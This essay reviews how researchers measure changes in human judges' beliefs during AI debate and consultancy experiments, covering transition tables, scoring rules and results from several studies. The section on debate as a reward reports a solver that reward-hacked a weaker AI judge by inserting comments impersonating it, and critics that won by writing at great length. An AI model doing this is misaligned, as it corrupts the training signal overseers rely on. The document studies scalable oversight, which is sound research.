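# Measuring how individual human judges change their minds in AI debate experiments

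## Debate, judges and two ways of counting changed minds

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two debaters, normally AI systems, argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers have since tried it on human judges several times, and have mostly reported only the share of judges whose verdict (the answer chosen at the end) was correct. That share doesn't show how many judges the debate moved from a wrong answer to the right one, or how many it moved the other way.

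### Why people may need help

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and the model can copy them. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In still harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help.

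In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of someone who rates code without being able to tell, from reading it, whether it will run. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which is how to reward the right behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. The problem also matters for alignment research itself, which many people hope to hand over to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this research is full of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many ratings, systematic mistakes remain, and a model trained on them can learn to exploit them.

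### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The judge's instruction can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers can also use the verdicts as a training signal. Kenton and colleagues (2026) did this with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and a weaker AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

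Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The debater for Alaska points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and now Alaska looks better. The debater for Bali answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has gone from Bali to Alaska and back to Bali, and would have chosen wrongly by stopping one statement earlier. A sequence like this, one judge's answers or credences on one question, is a belief path. (A credence is the probability a judge gives to an answer being true.)

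The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too big to show to anyone. A short debate can still settle the question because it follows a single branch, which the debaters choose. For example, suppose a debater states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge can't count them all. But the debater must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the part they disagree about until it contains a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

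Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A judge who checks one unopposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They present the result as an analogy, since a human judge is not an algorithm and real debaters are not perfect.

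With human judges, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. The claim can fail because the honest debater misses the refutation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even when the debater exposes a flaw, this helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. It could improve the judgement of a biased judge who is willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out, but worsen that of a judge who likes hearing the bias confirmed, because debaters would then win by confirming it. They suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they say this is only intuition and that nobody knows which side of the threshold people are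 on. If they are right about the bad case, some judges will leave a debate further from the truth than they entered it, and an experiment should be able to count them.

### What consultancy is for

To score a verdict, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In a common arrangement, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the questions are about a short story that the debaters have read but the judge has not.

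A judge who does well after a debate may have benefited simply from talking to somebody who knows the material. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, therefore compared debate with a setup they called consultancy. A single adviser, with no opponent, argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. The judge could question the adviser and then chose between the same two answers as in debate. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limit so that a round of consultancy allowed as much argument as a round of debate.

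Michael and colleagues meant this design as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person deals with a single expert who cannot be trusted. The even split also gives a baseline, because always believing the adviser would make a judge right 50% of the time. But it makes the adviser unusually bad, and they note that a model trained with RLHF may be right more often than that. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that consultancy can become artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. The objection seems partly right to me, but only if the comparison is with ordinary use of AI systems.

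If debate outperforms assigned-answer consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who is wrong half the time, but weaker evidence that debate would improve on an adviser who is usually right.

### The two-by-two table

Neither comparison shows what the judges believed before the debate. Without knowing that, nobody can separate the effect of the debate from knowledge the judges already had, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Researchers can solve this problem by asking the same judges the same question before and after the debate. Each round of asking is called a wave, and with two waves every judge falls into one of four cells.

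| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | Stayed right | Harmful reversal |
| Wrong before | Correction | Stayed wrong |

The net change is the share of judges who were correct after the debate minus the share who were correct before it. The gross flows are the number of corrections, where a judge moved from wrong to right, and the number of harmful reversals, where a judge moved from right to wrong. Both terms come from labour statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews the same households for several months in a row, so it can see who found work and who lost it as well as how the totals changed. Millions of people change employment status every month, even though the net changes are relatively small.

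*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 of them asked for a decision both before and after the advice. Sixteen of the studies measured the accuracy of the final decision, but that cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind for the better. The review's table has eight rows because it records whether the advice was correct, as well as whether the first and final decisions were. Four cells are enough for debate, since the judge hears a case for the right answer and a case for the wrong one in the same session. The eight rows are worth keeping for consultancy, because holding on to a right answer when a misleading adviser argues against it is different from holding on to it when the adviser agrees.

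### Two protocols with the same result

Two imaginary protocols, one steady and one volatile, each have 100 judges. In both, 50 judges are right beforehand and 60 afterward.

| Protocol | Stayed right | Harmful reversals | Corrections | Stayed wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 48 | 2 | 12 | 38 | 60 |
| Volatile | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

The net change is ten percentage points under both protocols. Someone who knew only the totals could not tell the protocols apart. Many other combinations would also give the same totals, from 10 corrections with no reversals to 50 corrections with 40 reversals.

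The flows matter even to a reader who cares only about the net change. The usual test for a before-and-after table is McNemar's, which Carro and colleagues use. It excludes judges who did not change their minds and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly as observed. That probability is about 1% for the steady protocol's 12 against 2 and about 28% for the volatile protocol's 40 against 30, so the same ten-point gain could easily be noise under the volatile protocol.

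To see what would happen with other judges, we can turn the counts into rates. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong judges who move to the right answer. The reversal rate, *r*, is the share of initially right judges who move to the wrong one. For the steady protocol, *c* is 12/50, or 0.24, and *r* is 2/50, or 0.04. For the volatile protocol, *c* is 0.80 and *r* is 0.60.

Now let *p* be the share of judges who begin right. A fraction 1 − *r* of them stay right, which contributes *p*(1 − *r*) to the final accuracy. The remaining 1 − *p* begin wrong, and a fraction *c* of those switch, which contributes (1 − *p*)*c*. So:

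accuracy after = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Subtracting *p* gives the net change, (1 − *p*)*c* − *pr*. As *p* rises there are fewer wrong judges to correct and more right ones to mislead. Gains and losses balance when (1 − *p*)*c* = *pr*, which rearranges to:

break-even starting accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *r*)

When judges' initial accuracy is above that point, the protocol lowers it. The point is 0.24/0.28, or about 86%, for the steady protocol and 0.80/1.40, or about 57%, for the volatile one. If judges start 70% right, the steady protocol raises their accuracy to about 74%, while the volatile one lowers it to 52%.

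Which protocol is better depends on how accurate the judges are at the start. With judges who start only 20% right, the volatile protocol reaches 72%, against 38% for the steady one. (Anyone who knew the judges were wrong that often could get 80% by reversing their initial answers.) In education research, Dellwo (2010) split the change between two tests into a gain and a loss, and proposed that the course with the larger gain and the smaller loss is more effective. That rule cannot rank these two protocols, because the volatile one has both a larger gain and a larger loss.

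*Transition Matrices* (2017) reports a real, less extreme table for one physics test question, which 16.2% of students answered correctly before instruction and 50% after. Of the students who first answered incorrectly, 44.2% switched to the right answer, and of those who first answered correctly, 16.7% switched to a wrong one. The break-even point from the formula is about 73%.

All of this assumes that the rates carry over to other judges, and they may well not. People who start out 90% right probably know more than people who start out 50% right and may be harder to mislead, in which case a break-even point calculated from the weaker group is too low. The counts are also so small that one more reversal under the steady protocol, three instead of two, would lower its break-even point from 86% to 80%. And some recorded reversals may not be changes of mind. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a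 guide for physics teachers, notes that a student who seems to have lost ground may have guessed correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. On a two-answer question, judges who guessed in both waves would be spread about evenly over the four cells and would appear to have correction and reversal rates of 50% each.

### Three things "converging on the truth" can mean

People who hope that debate leads judges to the truth may have any of three outcomes in mind.

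One is that average accuracy rises, which means net change is positive. This happens under both imaginary protocols, including the one in which 30 of the 50 judges who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

Another is that each judge's credence in the true answer tends to rise, whether the judge began right or wrong. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose six judges give the true answer a credence of 0.48 before a debate and 0.52 after, while four others fall from 0.95 to 0.55. If each judge picks the answer they think more likely, accuracy rises from 40% to 100%. Yet average credence in the true answer falls from 0.67 to 0.53, and the four judges who were rightly confident lose nearly all their confidence. Credence can also rise without any change in accuracy. If every judge moved from 0.10 to 0.40, they would all be much closer to the truth but would still pick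 the wrong answer.

The remaining sense is that judges come to agree with each other, which they can do even on a false answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that social influence made people's estimates less diverse and raised their confidence without making the group more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how estimates in a group that starts with a shared bias can bunch more tightly around the biased value. AI judges can conform too. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, Carro and colleagues saw judges give way to the majority whether or not it was right. Still, agreement is the only one of these outcomes that anyone can observe without already knowing the answer, and nobody knows the answer to the questions for which people would most want debate.

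## Judging debate by its final verdicts

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, judges' beliefs matter only as a means of training the debaters. A developer has a model debate a copy of itself and reinforces whatever wins the judge's verdict. If honest arguments beat dishonest ones, this training should make the debaters more honest, even if the judges learn nothing. The best reason to report the share of correct verdicts is that it equals the share of debates the honest side wins when one debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one.

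### The reward ignores where the judge started

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write the payoffs down. Call the question *x* and the two debaters' strategies *a* and *b*. The judge's decision *V* is 1 if the judge accepts the first debater's claim and 0 otherwise. Then:

first debater's expected payoff = P[*V*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1]

second debater's expected payoff = 1 − P[*V*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1]

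Neither line includes the judge's opinion before the debate. In the two-by-two table, the honest debater earns one point for a correction or for a judge who stayed right, and zero in the other two cells. The honest debater therefore averages 0.60 points per debate under both the steady and volatile protocols.

If the developer assigns the answers, rewarding debaters for how far they move the judge creates the same incentives as rewarding them for the judge's final credence. Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.3 in the true answer, and the honest debater can use an argument that raises it to 0.6 or a better one that raises it to 0.8. The rewards are 0.6 and 0.8 if based on final credence, and 0.3 and 0.5 if based on the change. The better argument leads by 0.2 either way, because neither argument can alter the starting credence.

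If debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 version, rewarding them for changing the judge's mind would do harm, because it would encourage them to defend whatever the judge finds least plausible. A debater who raised the judge's probability for a true answer from 0.90 to 0.95 would score 0.05, while one who raised it for a false answer from 0.10 to 0.30 would score 0.20.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment, which they scored by who won. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six that the debaters had picked. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates the liar had to name its false digit at the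 start, and without that requirement, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. If the honest player beats even the best liar, then honesty is the best strategy and a model trained to play well should learn to be honest.

### A score for how much honesty pays

Judge accuracy measures the advantage of honesty only when an honest and a dishonest debater face each other. It fails completely as a measure under OpenTrust, a protocol that Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In OpenTrust, the AI is free to choose its answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate on them without exercising any oversight.

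Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability *p*<sub>T</sub>. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving the false answer a probability *p*<sub>F</sub>. Then:

agent score difference = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

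If a judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means the AI does better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is correctly zero.

When two copies of the same model debate by speaking simultaneously, the two runs are identical because there is always one copy on each side. So *p*<sub>F</sub> equals 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>, and the score becomes the log-odds of the judge's final credence in the truth. Scoring the judge and scoring the incentive to be honest are therefore equivalent for this kind of debate, but not for consultancy.

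Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their measure around incentives, but it can also be used to calculate the average change in judges' beliefs. As a baseline, they score a judge who gets no help, assuming that the developer rewards the AI for agreeing with that judge. This score is the log-odds that the judge gave to the true answer beforehand. Subtracting this score from the score for simultaneous debate, with the same judges and questions, gives the average shift in log-odds during the debate.

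Their own test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as the debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite values, they replaced logarithms with squared errors, which makes the score equal to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>). Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and the unaided judge 1.24. The score for simultaneous debate corresponds to an average credence in the truth of about 0.85, compared with about 0.81 for the unaided judge. Debate was far better than consultancy but only slightly better than no help, on problems this judge could mostly solve alone.

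In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) criticize verdicts for a different reason. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters who argue honestly and win can influence what else a reader takes from the transcript by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

### Khan and colleagues' experiment

The first tests of debate on people were discouraging. In two studies published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue about hard reading-comprehension questions, for one turn in one study and two turns in the other. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

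The main positive result came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in late 2023 but a weak one by the standards of December 2026. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. A consultant got 300 words per round so that the transcripts were equally long. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Before each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

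Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a trial period. They selected judges for how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers, because selecting for accuracy would have required knowing the correct answers, which real overseers won't. In the main test, which began in December 2023, the judges gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. Some read a finished transcript, while others could question the models between rounds. Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

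Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues measured the 60% on a separate batch of 24 questions, because a person who has already seen a question can no longer judge it as a first-time reader. No judge gave an answer both before and after the same debate, so the 60% and 88% are not before-and-after figures.

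Even so, the totals limit what could have happened. If 60% had been the judges' starting accuracy in the main test, the formula for accuracy would allow only these rates:

| Protocol | Correct verdicts | Possible correction rate | Possible reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 70–100% | 0–20% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 45–100% | 0–37% |

The rates are linked, so a reversal rate of 20% in debate would require every judge who began wrong to switch to the right answer. When final accuracy is this high, there can be few harmful reversals, and verdicts alone can nearly rule out a protocol like the volatile one, which has a reversal rate of 60%. Verdicts are much less informative when final accuracy is 60% or 70%.

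Khan and colleagues also compared the judges with each other. Accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right answer, accuracy varied about as little as in debate. These differences between judges give some indication of who is easy to mislead, but not of how often each judge wavered, since a judge who scored 85% may have wavered in every debate or in none. The closest evidence on wavering is a survey from an earlier stage of the project, in which none of the 16 judges who replied said that they usually decided after the first round.

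The researchers then read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. One verdict could have several causes. In 4%, the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the recorded verdict was the other, which is a classification error rather than a mistaken belief.

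The most important finding for the training argument came from AI judges. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers, for instance by choosing among more drafts. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win debates on questions from the same collection, and judge accuracy rose again.

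Judges' accuracy can be misleading if debaters concede when they are wrong. Khan and colleagues noticed that models assigned a wrong answer sometimes did this. If a debater always conceded when it was wrong, every judge would be 100% accurate, but the experiment would not test debate with models that don't concede, which are the ones people worry about. The researchers chose tempting wrong answers and reworked their prompts to make concessions rarer, and they say it remains unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

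### Debate as a reward in 2026

The newer work is about the reward itself and uses AI models as judges. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second copy of that model critique it, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, this judge could see the whole problem, so it did not depend on the debaters for the evidence.

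Debate produced better labels than open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models: Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. It made no difference for the other two, which used gpt-oss and smaller Qwen models. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as they did under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider a drop in wrong acceptances more valuable than a drop in wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right one only wastes that answer.

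They also suggest that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the successful pairs and neither held for the other two, but with five pairs this is a plausible hypothesis and not much more. The gpt-oss judge checked the work for itself in 67–82% of the consultancies it judged correctly, but in only 16–31% of the debates. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict.

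Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a judge's verdicts. The model solved mathematics problems while a copy of it criticised the solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six of the eight favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

In a comparison run without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and accuracy held up as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the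 correct answers.

This supports the view that verdicts are what matters, but it also shows that measuring them once is not enough. The judge in the comparison run stayed the same, but its verdicts got worse because the model it was judging had learned to fool it. This can also happen in debate. In early trials with no word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will produce critics that hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment was measured with debaters that nobody had trained against the judge, so it might not hold after such training.

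### Good verdicts without oversight

Suppose a person can answer 30 out of 100 questions with certainty and has help from a model that is right 70% of the time. The person answers those 30 and copies the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 will be right. The combined score is 79%, which is higher than the model's 70% and the 65% the person would get alone by guessing the rest. But the person has caught none of the model's 21 mistakes on the 70 copied answers.

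In general, if a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on all kinds of questions, this strategy beats the model by *k*(1 − *m*). The gain is nine percentage points in the example, and it shrinks as the model improves, to one and a half points for a model that is right 95% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that something like this happened in an influential experiment. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who ended up with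 the wrong one), and people who sent none did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear for questions about long stories, where few people could have known the answer beforehand.

This evidence is indirect, because questions that are hard for both the person and the model would also lead to long conversations and wrong answers, even if cross-examination were useful. Recording what people believed before they talked to the model would have helped to separate the two explanations.

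Recchia and colleagues collected such records in two new experiments, with questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they chose an answer and gave a credence, talked to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and then gave a second credence. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read a one-turn debate, which consisted of a short argument for each side.

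Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. Accuracy was 73% among participants who had read both arguments and 69% among the rest. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer account of the study, reports that the odds participants gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but in 20 of those 72 cases the model had changed its answer and argued for the correct one.

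Reading both arguments made people follow the model less. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall, their verdicts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. Their final probabilities were further from the truth, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.376, against 0.329 for the others.

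The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a credence, read an answer by GPT-4 (June 2023 version), gave a second credence, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. The researchers told them that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions written by the model and meant to help them check its answer.

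The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers. On average, the odds they gave the true answer roughly tripled between their first report and their last. But on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, reading its answer made people more confident in that wrong answer, and their research to check it then increased their confidence further. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer.

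Neither experiment tested a multi-round debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about how promising such protocols are. Deference can't explain Khan and colleagues' result, because their consultants were wrong half the time and a debate has no obvious side to defer to. Deference becomes a danger when judges know, or can guess, which answer a usually reliable model would give on its own. The baseline to beat is then the model's own accuracy. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy by a frontier model.

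### What a first answer adds

An experimenter can compare protocols without asking judges anything beforehand. If the experimenter randomly assigns judges to debate, open consultancy or no help, and gives them all the same questions, the groups start out alike on average. Any difference in their verdicts beyond what chance would produce is then the average effect of the protocol. The same comparison would expose the deference strategy, because judges who only defer will not beat the model they defer to.

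A high average can still hide an incentive to lie. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that the judge may then reject any reply. Suppose the honest debater wins 98% of debates when the judge leans towards the truth, but only 40% when the judge leans towards the falsehood. If judges lean towards the truth five times out of six, the honest debater wins about 88% of all debates, the same share as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But the dishonest debater wins 60% of the remaining sixth, so a model that could guess a judge's leanings would learn to lie in those debates and tell the truth in the rest.

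Khan and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal this kind of problem, because they chose obscure stories so that judges would have no prior knowledge of them. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, and in Khan and colleagues' data, pooling up to six judgements raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But voting doesn't correct a false belief that most judges share. Breaking verdicts down by question would reveal some of these shared beliefs, but not the cases in which judges are wrong about different things. To find those cases, an experimenter has to know which answer each judge favoured before the debate.

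## The New York University debates: a credence after every round

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions at New York University between February and August 2023, using questions with known answers. Judges gave a credence before each session and after every round, and decided for themselves when to stop. Each session produced one belief path.

### Hidden stories and skilled debaters

The questions were about mid-twentieth-century science-fiction stories. Most people given only 45 seconds with the story had answered them incorrectly, while everyone given unlimited time had answered correctly. As in Khan and colleagues' later experiment, the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one without seeing the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so a full round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story.

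Nineteen people took part, as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student. The judges were always human, but in 163 of the sessions GPT-4 served as the debaters or the consultant. This was the 32,000-token version that OpenAI offered in 2023, which is far weaker than the models of December 2026.

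Each debate began with the judge giving a first credence. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge could comment or ask questions before giving a new credence and either ending the debate or asking for another round. Consultancy worked the same way, but with one adviser. Afterwards everyone learned the correct answer.

### A score that rewards honest credences

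At the end, each judge received a score:

judge's score = log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final credence in the true answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm is 0 for a credence of 1, −1 for 0.5, −2 for 0.25 and about −6.6 for 0.01, so a judge who is confidently wrong gets a very low score.

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Ignoring the penalty for rounds, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.88, while reporting 0.9 gives −1.10 and reporting 0.5 gives −1. No other report does as well as 0.7. A simpler rule that scored judges by the credence they gave the correct answer would reward exaggeration, because reporting 0.7 would score 0.58 on average and reporting 1 would score 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly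 proper if the honest forecast is the only one that maximises the expected score. The logarithmic score has this property and is also used by the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

The penalty of 0.05 per round doesn't change this, because it is the same whatever the judge reports. It affects only the decision to stop. Michael and colleagues chose the amount so that a judge who is 90% confident makes up for the penalty if another round raises that confidence to 92%. A judge at 50% needs a much larger gain and has to expect to reach about 63%. A judge who has learned nothing so far may therefore do best to give up, and in feedback sessions the group advised doing so when AI debaters were uninformative.

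Judges received hourly pay that did not depend on their scores. Their incentives were a leaderboard of average scores and a display of what they would score if either answer turned out to be correct.

To measure what a session taught a judge, Michael and colleagues compared the first and last credences in the true answer:

information gain = log<sub>2</sub>(last credence ÷ first credence)

Gains and losses are measured in bits. A judge whose credence in the truth rises from 0.5 to 1 gains one bit, and a judge whose credence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 loses one bit.

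### One question, four paths

As an illustration, Michael and colleagues published hand-picked transcripts of the same question under all four conditions. The question is about the story "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans (the correct answer) or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

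| Condition | Credence in the true answer | Rounds | Verdict | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.99 | 3 | Right | +0.99 |
| Human consultancy, for the false answer | 0.5 at first, between 0.3 and 0.54 on the way, 0.4 at the end | 11 | Wrong | −0.32 |
| GPT-4 debate | 0.6, then 0.5 six times, then 0.65 | 7 | Right | +0.12 |
| GPT-4 consultancy, for the true answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.99 | 3 | Right | +0.99 |

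In the human debate, the judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 0.3 after the opening statements. The judge wrongly complained that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, and apologised a round later. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge's credence ended at 0.99. The gain is log<sub>2</sub>(0.99/0.5), or 0.99 bits over three rounds, which is 0.33 bits per round. The score is log<sub>2</sub> 0.99 minus 0.15 for the three rounds, or about −0.16.

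The judge in the GPT-4 consultancy had the same information gain and score without ever leaning the wrong way. Information gain uses only the first and last credences, so it doesn't reflect the human judge's temporary lean toward the wrong answer, which came from a misreading. If that judge had stopped after one round, the verdict would have been wrong.

A two-by-two table of first and last answers also doesn't show when a judge switches answers and then switches back. In a consultancy about another story, "Muck Man", a judge began with a credence of 0.55 in the true answer. A human consultant arguing for the false one pushed it as low as 0.25. The judge kept demanding the text between quotations and found the passage that the consultant had been leaving out. The judge's credence was 0.9 after nine rounds, so the table would count this judge as having stayed right.

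### Right verdicts and almost no information

Human debate did best on every measure. Oddly, most verdicts in the other three conditions were right, yet the judges gained almost no information on average.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Bits per round | Average score | Average score without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.76 |
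| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | −0.95 |

The last column adds back the 0.05 deducted for each round. A judge who declared 50% at the start and left would score −1. Michael and colleagues conclude that, under their scoring rule, the average judge would have done better to flip a coin than to judge a human consultancy or either kind of GPT-4 session. The penalty for rounds accounts for most of that shortfall. Without it, the scores for those three conditions are all within 0.05 of −1, and the score for human debate is 0.24 above −1.

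GPT-4 debate ended in the right verdict 78% of the time, but the average gain was zero, so the judges who were wrong must have lost about three and a half times as much, on average, as the others gained. This was possible because nearly all judges started close to 0.5, where a judge could gain at most about one bit but lose far more. Raising credence in the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.99 gains 0.99 bits, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 loses 5.64. If every judge made one of these two moves, more than 85% would have to be right for the average gain to be positive.

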